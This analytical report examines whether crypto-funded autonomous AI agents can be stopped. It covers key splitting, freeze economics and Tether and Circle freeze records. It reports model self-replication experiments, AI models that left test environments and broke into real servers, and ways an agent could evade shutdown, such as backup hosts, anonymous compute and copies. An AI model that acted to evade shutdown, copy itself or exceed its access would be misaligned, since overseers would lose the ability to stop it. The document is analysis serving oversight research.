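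Payments from a treasury can also continue after the agent that directed them is switched off. Suppose a contract lets an agent choose a list of suppliers, and then lets each supplier collect 1 ether a month for as long as the money lasts. If somebody switches off the agent in March, the suppliers can still collect in April, because each payment requires only a transaction from the supplier. Anyone who wants to stop the payments has to deal with the suppliers or with one of the layers that control the money.

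Switching off a machine pauses an agent, rather than stopping it permanently, if the model, the key and the records survive elsewhere and somebody wants to use them. A permanent stop requires the loss of something that nobody can replace. Switching off the machine may permanently stop an agent with a single key in a single machine, but pausing an agent like Costanza is very different from stopping it permanently.

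### What more hosts and open models would change

If an agent has only one host, that host controls it. The usual remedy is to split the private key among several hosts, so that a certain number of them must cooperate to sign anything. Suzuki proposes this for a future version, in which no machine would ever have the whole key.

When a key is divided among n hosts, requiring more of them to cooperate makes the agent's money harder to steal but also makes the agent easier to stop. If k hosts must cooperate, any k of them can run the agent or agree to take its money. Stopping the agent takes n − k + 1 refusals, because fewer than k hosts are then left to run it.

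| Hosts needed to sign, out of five | Hosts needed to stop the agent | Hosts needed to take the money |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |

With five hosts, the last two columns always add up to six, so making an agent harder to stop also makes it easier to rob. Costanza avoids this trade-off because its money is controlled by a contract rather than a shared key. Any one accepted host can run a round, and the hosts can't take the treasury however many honest proofs they submit. But Costanza depends entirely on the contract accepting the right proofs and rejecting forged ones.

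Adding hosts also helps less if they depend on the same companies. A thousand machines with Intel TEEs all depend on valid signatures from Intel, and a flaw like ÆPIC Leak could affect many of them at once. Mathematical proofs would remove this dependence. They already work for Suzuki's 416 weights, but they are far too slow for the largest language models.

An agent that runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own machine depends on one fewer company. If tee_hee_he had done this, it would not have needed OpenRouter. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at the usual precision and about 35 gigabytes when compressed, so it fits on an ordinary hard disk, and no company can recall every copy. But running the model at a useful speed still takes expensive processors, which someone owns and pays to power.

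Suzuki lists the additions that would together remove the present means of halting the agent. The agent would earn its own money, so no funder could stop it by cutting off its funds. Its key would be in a TEE or divided among hosts, a committee would replace the single oracle, and the agent could create successors with keys derived from its own. Suzuki counts a TEE as enough to end the operator's control over the machine. That seems too generous, because the owner of a single TEE can still unplug it. Preventing this would require dividing the work among independent hosts.

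For this reason, Suzuki regards the current dependencies as safety features, and wants a way to pause the agent by vote to be in place before anyone builds an agent that can both earn and reproduce. A quorum of the oracle committee could then suspend an agent that others had flagged as dangerous. The developers would have to include this function before giving up their power to change the programs, because nobody could add it afterwards.

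## Why might an agent that can be stopped be left running?

A committee with a pause function, like the one Suzuki proposes, still has to decide to use it. Elem and Talmon count 601 attacks on crypto projects between 2016 and 2026 in which somebody could at least in theory have intervened, and only 130 in which somebody did.

### Five conditions

An intervention against an agent works only if all of the following hold:

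1. Somebody notices the harm.
2. Somebody links it to the agent's address or machine.
3. A person who controls one of the layers also has the authority to use that control.
4. That person judges that the benefit outweighs the cost.
5. They act before the agent moves or spends the money.

A theft can succeed when just one of the conditions for stopping it is missing. Elem and Talmon describe the theft of $625 million from the Ronin bridge in March 2022, which nobody detected for six days. Euler, a lending service that lost $197 million a year later, had no emergency switch that anyone could use immediately, and recovered money only by negotiating with the attacker. On the Sonic blockchain in November 2025, the operators froze suspected addresses within two hours, but 78.5% of the funds still got away.

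### A simple model of the decision

Let p be the confidence that the address belongs to the agent causing the harm, H the harm that an intervention would prevent, and C its legal, political and technical cost. Somebody who has noticed the harm and has the authority to act will intervene successfully if

p × H > C, and response time < escape time.

The first part can also be written as H > C/p. The value C/p is the enforcement threshold in dollars of harm.

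Suppose each case costs $100,000, mostly for investigators and lawyers, and p is 0.5. The threshold is then $200,000. Suppose also that each dollar frozen prevents a dollar of harm. The table compares one rich agent with 1,000 poor ones that together hold the same amount of money.

| | One agent with $20 million | 1,000 agents with $20,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit per case | $10 million | $10,000 |
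| Cost per case | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Decision | Intervene | Leave all of them running |
| Expected benefit of stopping all | $10 million | $10 million |
| Cost of stopping all | $100,000 | $100 million |

A lower cost would change the decision about the small agents, but more certainty wouldn't, because even at p = 1 the benefit is only $20,000 per case. If one $100,000 investigation exposed a builder behind all 1,000 agents, and each freeze then cost $500, stopping them all would cost $600,000 and be well worth it. Many small agents are therefore protected only as long as investigators have to treat them as separate cases.

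Records of freezes suggest that C can be far below $100,000. Bitquery's *The Tether Freeze Regime* (2026) covers every address Tether froze on Ethereum and Tron up to 12 August 2026. The median balance was $53,300 on Ethereum and $64,744 on Tron, and 1,477 of the addresses held less than $1,000. So Tether freezes sums as small as $20,000, at least once it knows the address. For a small agent holding USDT, the first two conditions are probably the harder ones to meet.

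In the model, if an agent doesn't expect a freeze, its escape time is how long its money lasts. If it spends $10,000 a day, $20 million lasts about five and a half years and $20,000 lasts two days, so an agent with little money may have spent everything before an investigation begins.

Elem and Talmon model an earlier decision, which is what emergency powers a project should create in the first place. They look for the design with the lowest expected cost:

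S + Σ Pr(h) × (T × D(h) + B)

S is the trust a project loses because the power exists, even if nobody uses it. Pr(h) is the probability of an incident of type h, D(h) is the damage it does per minute, T is the time needed to contain it, and B is the one-off disruption to everyone else.

A quick response prevents more loss when the damage is fast. Against a thief who takes $1 million a minute, keyholders who respond in 30 minutes limit the loss to $30 million, while a vote that takes seven weeks protects nothing. Against an agent that does $1,000 of harm a day, the same keyholders save only about $49,000 compared with the vote. If pausing a contract cost its other users $100,000, the agent would have to do harm at that rate for more than three months before a pause paid off. Emergency powers designed for thefts are therefore poorly suited to slow harm, even if it adds up to a large sum over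 the years.

### Large thefts left alone and small sums frozen

The table lists known interventions and non-interventions by dollar value, followed by three cases measured in coins. The last column is a judgement about the main reason. Several rows come from Elem and Talmon, the Drift figures from DL News' *Drift degen sues Circle, alleging stablecoin giant ‘did nothing’ during $295m hack* (2026), and the bitcoin row from U.Today's *Schwartz Compares Arbitrum's Emergency to Bitcoin's 2010 Bug*.

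| Case | At stake | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binance theft, stablecoins, 2026 | About $2.7 billion | Frozen | Issuers could act alone |
| Binance theft, ether and bitcoin, 2026 | About $2.4 billion | No freeze | No issuer; little support for a rule change |
| Bybit theft, 2025 | Almost $1.5 billion | No fork | The ether was already moving |
| Ronin bridge, 2022 | $625 million | Partly frozen | Nobody noticed for six days |
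| BNB Chain bridge, 2022 | $570 million | Validators halted the chain | Few people had to agree |
| Drift, 2026 | $230 million | Circle did not freeze it | No court order |
| Euler, 2023 | $197 million | Negotiated return | No emergency switch |
| Venezuelan state oil company, 2026 | $182 million | Tether froze it | The issuer could act alone |
| Cetus theft on Sui, 2025 | $162 million | Frozen, then returned | Validators agreed quickly |
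| KelpDAO theft, Arbitrum One, 2026 | $71 million | Council moved it | Nine signatures were enough |
| Balancer theft, Gnosis Chain, 2025 | $9.4 million | Hard fork after about 30 days | An earlier freeze held the money in place |
| Wisconsin scam victim, 2025 | $381,000 | Circle froze it at once | Court order |
| Tornado Cash, 2022 | $75,000 | Circle froze it | US sanctions |
| Bitcoin bug, 2010 | 184 billion new bitcoin | Rules changed, history rewound | The whole currency was at risk |
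| The DAO, 2016 | About 12 million ether | Hard fork | Money locked in place; broad support |
| Parity wallets, 2017 | 514,000 ether | No fork | Too little support |

Size alone doesn't predict the outcome, since Circle froze $75,000 in one case and did not freeze $230 million in another. But the 130 attacks that led to an intervention were larger on average. They involved $7.51 billion of the $9.60 billion at stake in all 601 attacks, or about $58 million each, compared with $4.4 million for the rest. A few very large thefts raise the first average, but the gap is what the model predicts if p and C are roughly the same everywhere. The table shows how much they vary. Most of the successful interventions needed only an issuer or a small group to agree, and in most of them a victim or a government had asked for help.

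The council on Arbitrum One was at first inclined to leave the KelpDAO money alone, said Steven Goldfeder, a co-founder of the company that develops Arbitrum, according to COINTURK's *Arbitrum’da 30.000 ETH’lik ani müdahale sonrası merkeziyet tartışması yeniden alevlendi*. Then one member suggested a way to intervene with minimal side effects. Bitcoinist (2026) reports that law enforcement had also given the council information about the thief's identity, and that the members debated for hours. The member's suggestion left the sum at stake unchanged but changed C, because the council no longer had to choose between inaction and a disruptive measure.

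### How long freezes take

Tether took 30 minutes to freeze funds after the Binance theft, which is unusually fast. Wu and colleagues found 116 episodes on Ethereum, worth $73.7 million in total, in which funds left an address while Tether's keyholders were still approving the freeze. The median delay was 5.3 hours. Another eight freezes failed between October 2021 and February 2024 because Tether's transactions ran out of gas, the allowance for computation that a sender sets in advance.

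Detection takes much longer than approval. In 2026, only about a fifth of Tether's freezes came within a week of the address first receiving funds, according to Bitquery. The share of money that had already left rises with that interval:

| Time from first funds to freeze | Gone on Ethereum | Gone on Tron |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 days | 41.0% | 71.9% |
| 8 to 30 days | 71.9% | 82.1% |
| 31 to 180 days | 71.7% | 94.8% |
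| More than 180 days | 88.3% | 99.2% |

The table can't establish Bitquery's conclusion that Tether's success depends almost entirely on its speed. An address in use for a year has had more time for ordinary spending, and its owner may have done nothing suspicious until the last week. Wu and colleagues' figures are better evidence of the cost of delay because they start when Tether had already begun to act.

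Tether freezes funds much more reliably when a government supplies the address. It has frozen all 180 US-sanctioned addresses that Bitquery checked.

### When Circle waited for a court

The theft from Drift, a trading platform on Solana, on 1 April 2026 met nearly all five conditions. People on social media alerted Circle within an hour, and the public ledger showed where the money was. The thieves took about eight hours to move it to Ethereum as USDC through Circle's own transfer service and exchange it for ether. Smaller companies froze some of the stolen assets, but Circle didn't, and a Drift customer has sued it, accusing it of negligence and of aiding the thieves.

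Nine days after the theft, Circle said in *When Open Systems Are Tested* (2026) that it freezes USDC only when an appropriate authority legally compels it to. It argues that this rule protects holders from arbitrary or politically motivated interference. It also argues that the technology for faster action exists, but the law to authorise it doesn't yet. Circle wants a safe harbour, which would protect a company from liability if it froze money in good faith and turned out to be wrong.

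Circle has faced similar complaints in cases other than Drift. Protos' *Circle’s refusal to ‘burn and reissue’ stolen USDC angers prosecutors, report* mentions an investigator's allegation that Circle waited for a court order in January 2026 while $3 million in stolen funds remained publicly visible. It also mentions criticism of Circle's slow response to the $42 million theft from the trading platform GMX in 2025, after which tens of millions in USDC were converted to DAI. A Milwaukee County detective told the journalists' consortium ICIJ that he had seen more than a dozen cases in which Circle declined a police request or received a court order too late.

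A company doesn't always carry out a court order either. In August 2025 a Wisconsin court told Circle to freeze about 381,000 USDC that a scammer had taken from a local man, and Circle complied immediately. In December a judge ordered it to cancel those tokens and issue new ones to the sheriff. Circle replied that it had no technical way to do this and that the court had no jurisdiction over it. Prosecutors then filed a criminal complaint.

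Fear of liability fits Circle's conduct better than the financial motive that New York prosecutors suspect. They suspect it because Circle earns interest on the reserves behind frozen tokens. That interest might explain a reluctance to return money, but it poorly explains a refusal to freeze, because frozen tokens can't be redeemed and Circle would earn more by freezing more of them.

Circle froze funds much faster after the Binance theft. *Behind Binance Hack, a Reckoning Over Who Controls Crypto* (Weeks and Kharif, 2026) reports that Circle acted at the request of both Binance and the US government, and that it had insisted on court orders "until recently". Because this is a single case and the US government was involved, it is weak evidence that Circle would now act on a private company's request alone, or on a warning about an AI agent.

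### Harms that trigger no alarm

Almost every intervention in the table followed a theft, a fraud or a government sanction, but an agent could do serious harm without any of these.

Suppose an agent earns money by translating documents and spends it on thousands of misleading posts about a vaccine. Its customers and suppliers are satisfied. The people who skip the vaccine don't know the agent exists, so none of them will ask Circle for help. H may be large, but nobody can measure it or show which illnesses the agent caused.

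The posts may also be legal. A company that freezes funds only when legally required to would have no reason to act, and a company that acts on its own judgement would be punishing lawful speech. Hosts have more freedom, because they can usually drop a customer for breaking their terms of service. But a host that sees only an encrypted program and a paid bill has little basis for doing so.

An agent's popularity raises C. Some agents, such as those on Spore.fun, sell their own tokens. If 5,000 people hold an agent's tokens, worth $50 million in total, and the agent does $100 million of harm spread over 10 million people, stopping it would cost each holder about $10,000 and save each victim about $10. The holders have far more reason to organise, hire lawyers and campaign, even though the total harm is twice their total loss. Some of them may also run validators or sit on the council that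 has to decide whether to stop the agent.

Elem and Talmon's study of online reactions suggests that people like refunds more than pauses. They scored posts from −1 (hostile) to +1 (supportive) with software that counts positive and negative words. Posts about recovering stolen money averaged +0.24, and posts about emergency pauses averaged −0.13. The difference is only suggestive, because each group had just 50 posts and the scoring method is crude. But if an agent has stolen nothing, there is no money to refund, so anyone who wants to stop it has to defend a pause alone, which seems to be the less popular measure.

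Countries may also disagree about whether an agent has done anything wrong. *Forsage* (2021), a study of a pyramid scheme that ran as a smart contract, notes that other regions may not consider an address on one region's blocklist criminal. The dispute over the Binance money is milder, because everyone agrees that it was stolen. But Thompson (2026), in *DOJ Seeks Forfeiture of $1.1B in USDC Tied to Binance Hack*, reports that Circle has stressed that its freeze doesn't determine who owns the USDC. According to *Stablecoins* (2026), the Abu Dhabi court scheduled a hearing for 1 December on whether Circle and others must hand the frozen money to Binance. The US government also claims the USDC. If two courts disagreed about whether an agent was harmful, an issuer that obeyed one might be liable in the other, so waiting would be the safest choice.

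### Should intervention be easier?

The model so far has a serious flaw. For the agent with $20 million, p × H exceeds C as soon as p is above 0.5%, so it would justify a freeze that was almost certainly a mistake. It leaves out the harm to an innocent holder. If W is that harm, the condition becomes

p × H > C + (1 − p) × W.

If freezing an innocent person's $20 million does $20 million of harm, the probability p that the owner isn't innocent has to be just over 50% to justify a freeze. If the freeze is short and does only a tenth of that harm, a p of about 10% is enough.

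Wrongful freezes seem to be common. Tether has released 1,303 of the 11,045 addresses it froze, and on Ethereum their owners waited a median of 386 days. Bitquery regards nearly all of these freezes as mistakes because labelling services had only ever flagged four of the 1,303 addresses as illicit. But the same services had flagged only about 5% of the addresses that are still frozen, so the lack of a flag is limited evidence of a mistake. Some addresses may have been released because a case was settled. Even if only half of the releases corrected a mistake, hundreds of people lost access to their money for months. Weeks and Kharif report that, according to customers, Tether sometimes charges a fee to return tokens.

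Circle has frozen about a quarter as many addresses on Ethereum as Tether, but has reversed 27.6% of its freezes, compared with Tether's 11.3%. Circle's stricter policy has not produced a lower reversal rate. Circle may make more mistakes per freeze, or it may be more willing to correct them.

A low threshold for freezing funds also makes issuers easier to pressure. Lorenzo Valente of the investment firm ARK Invest defended Circle's inaction over Drift by arguing that if an issuer freezes money because of posts on social media, "anyone loud enough can trigger action". Omid Malekan, a professor quoted in Blockworks' *Frozone of DeFi*, objects to a company executive making such decisions for everyone. An expert interviewed for *Forsage* thought it unjust to hold a user's funds without an explicit request from the police or a court. These objections concern property rights and the abuse of power,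 and would apply even if issuers rarely made mistakes.

Those who want faster action reply that failing to act also harms people. Austin Campbell, another professor quoted by Blockworks, argues that a bank would have frozen accounts as suspicious as those of the Drift thieves. He also says that US anti-money-laundering law already protects companies that freeze funds but not those that ignore known crimes, which contradicts Circle's account of the law. The Drift lawsuit may settle part of this disagreement, but it rests on a new theory that the ability to freeze tokens creates a duty to do so in real time. A reporter cited by Blockworks says no traditional bank has that duty.

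For thefts, it is probably best to set a low threshold for a brief freeze and a much higher one for keeping the money frozen or seizing it. The thief can't spend the money during the brief freeze, and an innocent holder loses access to it for a few days. Elem and Talmon also recommend that projects publish their criteria before an incident, so that nobody has to invent them under pressure. But if the criteria include a minimum sum, whoever deploys an agent can keep its treasury just below that sum.

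A brief freeze is harsher for an AI agent than for most people. An agent that pays for its computing every day from a single address might lose its machine within hours, and perhaps its only private key with it, so releasing the money later could be too late. Anyone who freezes such an agent's money therefore needs nearly as much confidence as they would to switch it off.

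## What damage can stopping the agent or freezing its money fail to prevent?

Even if a harmful agent's host shuts down its machine and Circle freezes its USDC the same afternoon, the agent may already have deployed a contract that works without it, paid people who are still working for it, or started a copy on another machine. Having one working way to stop the agent or freeze its money is therefore weak evidence that the risk is small.

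### Contracts that no longer need the agent

A contract that an agent has deployed can keep operating without the model and machine the agent needs to make decisions, because anyone can use it by sending a transaction. In the hypothetical pyramid scheme described earlier, new victims would pay the transaction fees themselves as they joined. Marino and Juels warn of a "long tail" of such harm. A mistake can cause such harm too, because a contract with a bug stays at its address just as a fraudulent one does.

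If a pyramid scheme takes USDC, Circle can block the contract's address so that nobody can pay in. If it takes ether on Ethereum, the authorities can mostly just warn people and remove the website that leads them to the contract. Tornado Cash lost most of its users after similar measures, and a pyramid scheme also depends on a steady supply of people. These measures would do much less against a contract that needs only one person to respond, such as one that offers a reward for a crime.

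Ari Juels, Ahmed Kosba and Elaine Shi gave the first detailed warning about such contracts in 2016. Criminals have little reason to trust each other, and they can't sue a partner who doesn't pay. They don't need to do either if a contract already holds the reward and will pay it automatically. The researchers feared that criminal smart contracts could "enable new underground ecosystems".

Allen and colleagues return to the idea under the name "rogue smart contracts" and class it as a future risk. Before the contract pays, its code has to verify that the crime took place, but the evidence is usually in news reports or documents that ordinary contract code can't interpret. This limited such contracts, and Allen and colleagues say AI could solve the problem because a language model can read the evidence. The crimes they consider include vandalism, harassment, the theft of company secrets and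 the exposure of whistleblowers.

A reward contract of this kind doesn't depend on the agent that created it, but it still needs an oracle to run the model that judges each claim, and the oracle's operator can refuse. Allen and colleagues propose that oracles refuse requests that look dangerous. A question about one news article may seem innocent, so the model would also need to see the contract's code. Even then, it would refuse some lawful requests and accept some criminal ones, and somebody could set up an oracle that refuses nothing.

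The model could also judge wrongly. In one test that Allen and colleagues cite, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, correctly settled 89.3% of 1,660 questions from the betting site Polymarket. People answering questions for a similar service were right 98.2% of the time. Newer models probably do better, but even a small chance of not being paid might deter someone who would be risking prison.

Marino and Juels acknowledge the objection that these are familiar blockchain harms with a new perpetrator. The objection seems right for a contract that is already running, because its victims lose the same amount whether a person or an AI agent wrote the code. But an agent could write many more such contracts, and switching it off prevents that.

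### What a freeze can't undo

Marino and Juels recount that an agent named Lobstar Wilde tried to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000 instead. The mistake happened in a single payment, so an off switch could not have prevented it even if somebody had been watching.

In a slower case, the damage can exceed the money lost. Suppose an agent starts with $100,000 in USDC on 1 March, and somebody switches it off and freezes its address on 10 March.

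| What the agent did with the money | Sum | After 10 March |
|---|---|---|
| Paid a company in advance for three months of misleading posts | $30,000 | The posts continue unless somebody stops the company |
| Bought stolen customer records and published them | $20,000 | Copies keep circulating |
| Sent money to an unidentified person | $10,000 | Circle can freeze it only if somebody traces it while it is still in USDC |
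| Promised a programmer payment on delivery | $15,000 | The money is frozen, and the programmer will probably stop on hearing this |
| Kept the rest | $25,000 | The money is frozen |

The freeze blocks $40,000, or 40% of the money, but prevents little of the harm the agent had already paid for. Its main benefit is stopping the programmer's payment. Freezes work better against helpers who expect payment later than against those already paid.

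Allen and colleagues argue that agents need limits set in advance because an agent gets a bad reputation only after it has done damage. They suggest spending caps, limits on the number of transactions, and automatic suspension when an agent's spending looks abnormal. With a cap of $1,000 a day, the agent in the example could have spent at most $10,000 by 10 March. Putting the cap in an immutable contract with no owner would make the agent safer, because neither the agent nor its builder could raise it.

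But a cap limits only spending, and some harm costs very little to cause. If the agent had stolen the customer records itself, publishing them would have cost almost nothing.

### Outsiders can refill the account

Circle's block on an address covers only Circle's tokens. The same address can still receive ether, and the agent can still spend it with its private key. Supporters can also send USDC to a new address or pay the agent's host directly. Even a seizure takes only the money that is there at the time.

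Some supporters would have a financial reason to help, such as holding the agent's token. Others might have personal reasons to keep paying for an agent that earns nothing. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) presents a design for a speculative service in which an agent carries out a dead person's wishes and anyone may add to its funds. One participant, who came from a tradition of ancestor veneration, imagined grandchildren sending the agent cryptocurrency as an offering, which it would spend on its own computing.

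Refilling the agent's funds helps it only if it still has its private key and a machine to run on, and sanctions could deter donors who worry about being identified. A refill is a more serious problem if it pays for a copy of the agent on a machine nobody has found.

### From separate skills to working copies

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published an early systematic test called RepliBench in 2025. It tested whether AI models could obtain resources, get hold of a model's weights, install the model on new machines, and stay there. In the best-known result, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, passed more than half the time on 15 of 20 families of tasks.

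That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the model had ten attempts at each task and needed to succeed only once. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on 7% of them will pass a task about half the time. RepliBench also tested each skill separately rather than having a model complete the whole sequence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models did well at obtaining computing power but had mixed results in other areas.

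Later models improved quickly. Success rates on the UK AI Security Institute's simplified replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) reports tests of the whole sequence, in which agents were told to break into a server and install a working copy of an AI model there. The table leaves out attempts that the agent refused.

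| Agent's model | Model it copied | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |

The Claude and GPT models copied an open-weight model because they had no access to their own weights. Their results show that they could create another capable agent, but not that they could escape their developers' control. Qwen3.6-27B did copy itself. In a separate demonstration, it spread from a machine in Canada to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers gave it one instruction at the start and didn't intervene until they ended the test.

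These servers were easy targets. The researchers had given each one a single known type of weakness, no defences and a suitable processor, and had told the agent where to find it. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding machines that an agent can both break into and run a model on.

Two later projects suggest that this obstacle may be shrinking. *Import AI 467* (Clark, 2026) describes a prototype computer worm from researchers at Toronto, Cambridge and elsewhere that runs its AI model on the processors of the machines it infects. In October, Anthropic reported tests with poorly secured household devices, such as Android TV boxes. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process, though Anthropic had removed some of the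 security steps. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters managed the individual steps but struggled to complete the whole process. Anthropic expected them to do so by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate.

### Is replication still out of reach?

Allen and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that replication onto outside infrastructure "remains out of reach". They relied on RepliBench, in which models struggled in particular with identity checks. This was already out of date as a claim about what models can do, because Air and colleagues had demonstrated copying across four countries in May. However, the copies ran on machines that belonged to the experiment, and nobody was trying to remove them.

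*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), a review, calls the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative". It finds no study in which a model kept replicating while also having to acquire resources and avoid detection. That gap still matters, but the review bases its rating on two 2025 studies, including RepliBench, so the rating understates the evidence for the individual steps of replication and is about right for long-term survival.

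AI models have also reached outside machines by accident. In July 2026, OpenAI's models left a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models (Boston 25 News, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*). Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026).

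Neither incident is known to have involved a model copying itself. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes full escape, which had not happened by October, from breaking in and breaking out, which both had. Vishal Misra, a computing professor quoted by Boston 25 News, blames lax security and says the agents did what their training had taught them.

Misra's point is about motive. The UK AI Security Institute likewise had found no evidence by late 2025 that models try to replicate without being told to. This is less reassuring when somebody builds an agent to be unstoppable, because the builder can tell it to make copies.

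### A second host before the first one closes

An agent with a wallet could avoid the hardest part of those experiments, finding a vulnerable server with a suitable processor, by renting a suitable machine. Air and colleagues put the price of a machine that can run Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour. At $1.50 an hour, or $36 a day, $500 paid in advance would keep a second host running for about two weeks.

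Suppose the agent rents that second host on its first day, as a backup, and sends some ether to a new address for the copy to use. A month later, Circle freezes the original address and the first host unplugs its machine. The copy continues because the agent had already paid for the second host and given the copy its own money. To stop both, investigators would have had to find both hosts and both addresses and act against them at about the same time.

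Some agents are much easier to copy than the ones Air and colleagues tested, whose larger model takes up about 119 gigabytes. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a forum post, points out that agents built with frameworks like OpenClaw consist mainly of about 50 kilobytes of text files. A copy can run on an ordinary computer as long as a company hosting a model is willing to serve it.

Copying also uses up the money faster. At $36 a day per host and with no new income, $20,000 lasts about 555 days on one host, 111 days on five, or less than six days on 100. More copies make an agent harder to find and switch off completely, but a freeze can still matter after the agent has spread, because the copies will eventually need money that somebody might be able to freeze.

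An agent that steals computing power doesn't need money to pay for it. The number of copies grows as long as each one makes, on average, more than one new copy before somebody removes it. In tests by Air and colleagues, making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes. Companies took a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 industry report they cite. Growth on real networks would be slower because the agent would have to find its own targets and would sometimes fail.

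### Do identity checks, monitoring and scarce hardware still limit copying?

The best counterargument is that an agent still has to get computing power from someone. A large cloud company usually requires a payment card and may ask for identification. It can also watch for abuse and close accounts. Suitable processors are expensive. These obstacles don't all apply equally to companies that sell computing for cryptocurrency without accounts.

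Identity checks are the weakest of the three at such companies. Hu and Long write that Venice.ai sells access to open-weight models for cryptocurrency and requires no account. An agent could therefore buy access without passing an identity check. They also mention Phala, a network that rents out TEEs. Their work is speculative design, so they don't test whether an agent could rely on these services for long. A seller could refuse payments from a sanctioned address, but the agent could pay from a new one.

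Monitoring is only partly effective. Marino and Juels note that suppliers may not know that their customer is an agent. Without accounts, a seller also has trouble noticing that 50 purchases serve copies of the same agent, and can't cut off a customer by closing its account. If the agent runs in a TEE, the seller can't inspect its program either. A service that answers an agent's questions could in principle screen them for signs of harm. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual processor use and network scanning as signs of replication, but the first two are also routine for legitimate AI businesses, and an agent that pays for its machines wouldn't need to scan networks for machines to break into.

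An agent needs hardware however it pays, but for a model the size of Qwen3.6-27B, about $36 a day is a low barrier. The strongest models are harder to obtain and run, because their developers keep the weights private and they may need far more equipment. An agent that buys anonymously is therefore mostly limited to open-weight models, which the UK AI Security Institute placed four to eight months behind the best private ones in late 2025. That gap only briefly delays access to dangerous abilities.

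The sellers are still companies, or networks of machines that people own. If most anonymous agents buy from a few sellers, a court order against those sellers could stop many copies at once, including copies that nobody had identified. The order would also cut off lawful customers, and new sellers could offer the same open-weight models from another country.

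## How can a claim of unstoppability be checked layer by layer?

The word "unstoppable" is too vague to check on its own. Answering five questions makes the claim specific enough to compare with a contract's code, a company's terms or a blockchain log.

1. What exactly would be unstoppable? It could be the contract's code, the money, the decision-maker or the effects of what the agent has already done. The IC3 definition concerns the decision-maker, so proof that nobody can seize a treasury doesn't show that an agent meets it.
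2. Who would be unable to stop it? *Self-Sovereign Agent* is unusually precise about this. Besides economic independence, its full definition requires that an agent can move, copy or restart itself elsewhere, "making unilateral shutdown by any single actor practically difficult". An agent whose owner can easily switch it off alone therefore fails the full definition, however much it earns. Several actors together might still stop an agent that meets it.
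3. For how long? Suzuki writes that no developer could act as tee_hee_he "during the run". The qualification matters because the program was due to release its passwords after seven days.
4. At what cost? Anyone willing to forfeit enough bonds can silence Costanza, so a claim that nobody can do so needs a number of days and a sum of money. The cost also includes harm to bystanders.
5. On what evidence? A builder's announcement mainly shows what the builder intended. Code shows what each party is able to do, and logs show what they have done, but neither shows what they would be willing to do next time.

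### Where to look

The table lists the records that would answer these questions for each layer.

| Layer | What to look up | What it establishes | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private key | The program that created the key, with the TEE's proof that this program ran; a custodian's terms | Whether the program can reveal the key | Whether somebody has broken into the TEE |
| Contract code | Source code, owner, logic contract and log of changes, for this contract and every contract it calls | Who can edit the code, pause withdrawals or take money | Who controls the owner's address |
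| Inclusion | A rollup's rules for forced inclusion; data on Ethereum's relays and builders | How long an operator can delay a payment | Whether most validators would join a boycott |
| Consensus rules | A rollup's upgrade contracts, with signatures and delays; on Ethereum, the software nodes run | Who can change the rules, and how fast | Whether enough of them would agree |
| Token | The token's contract and the issuer's terms | Whether the issuer can freeze or destroy tokens | When the issuer would act |
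| Payment services | The terms of facilitators and exchanges | On what grounds they may refuse the agent | Whether a competitor would accept it |
| Decision-maker | Contracts with hosts and model suppliers; the agent's settings; a test in which somebody switches off its machine | Who can halt the agent, and whether it restarts | Whether undisclosed copies exist |

These records go out of date. L2BEAT counts about eight critical changes a year to Base's core contracts. The latest on its October 2026 profile was on 7 October, so a check from September would have missed it. The people who hold the keys can change too. According to Base, its Security Council members' terms were set to end in October 2026 for one group and in January 2027 for the other.

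The current code isn't enough either, because it wouldn't reveal a temporary change like the ones Arbitrum's council made.

### An agent with $100,000

Suppose an agent keeps $100,000 in four places and controls all of it with one private key that nobody else has. One of the places is a lending pool that has no owner or upgrade key, holds 5 million USDT in total and lets depositors withdraw to any address.

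| Holding | Who could freeze or take it without the agent's key | Who else would be affected |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 in USDC on Base | Circle; Base's two committees acting together | Nobody |
| $10,000 in ether on Arbitrum One | Nine of the twelve members of Arbitrum's Security Council | Nobody |
| $10,000 in USDT in the lending pool on Ethereum | Tether, by blocking the pool's address | Every other depositor |
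| $30,000 in ether on Ethereum | Only Ethereum's users, by changing the rules | Everyone who uses Ethereum |

An issuer or the holders of a rollup's upgrade keys can therefore reach $60,000 without affecting anyone else's money. Tether can reach another $10,000 only by also freezing other people's deposits. The remaining $30,000 is out of reach unless Ethereum's rules change or somebody obtains the key. A thief with the key could take the whole $100,000.

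The entry for Arbitrum One is based on the council's April 2026 intervention, which the Arbitrum Foundation described in its notice. Robby Greenfield, who replied to the notice and supported the action, pointed out that nothing in the method limits it to stolen money. Arbitrum said the intervention had affected no other users, according to The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit*.

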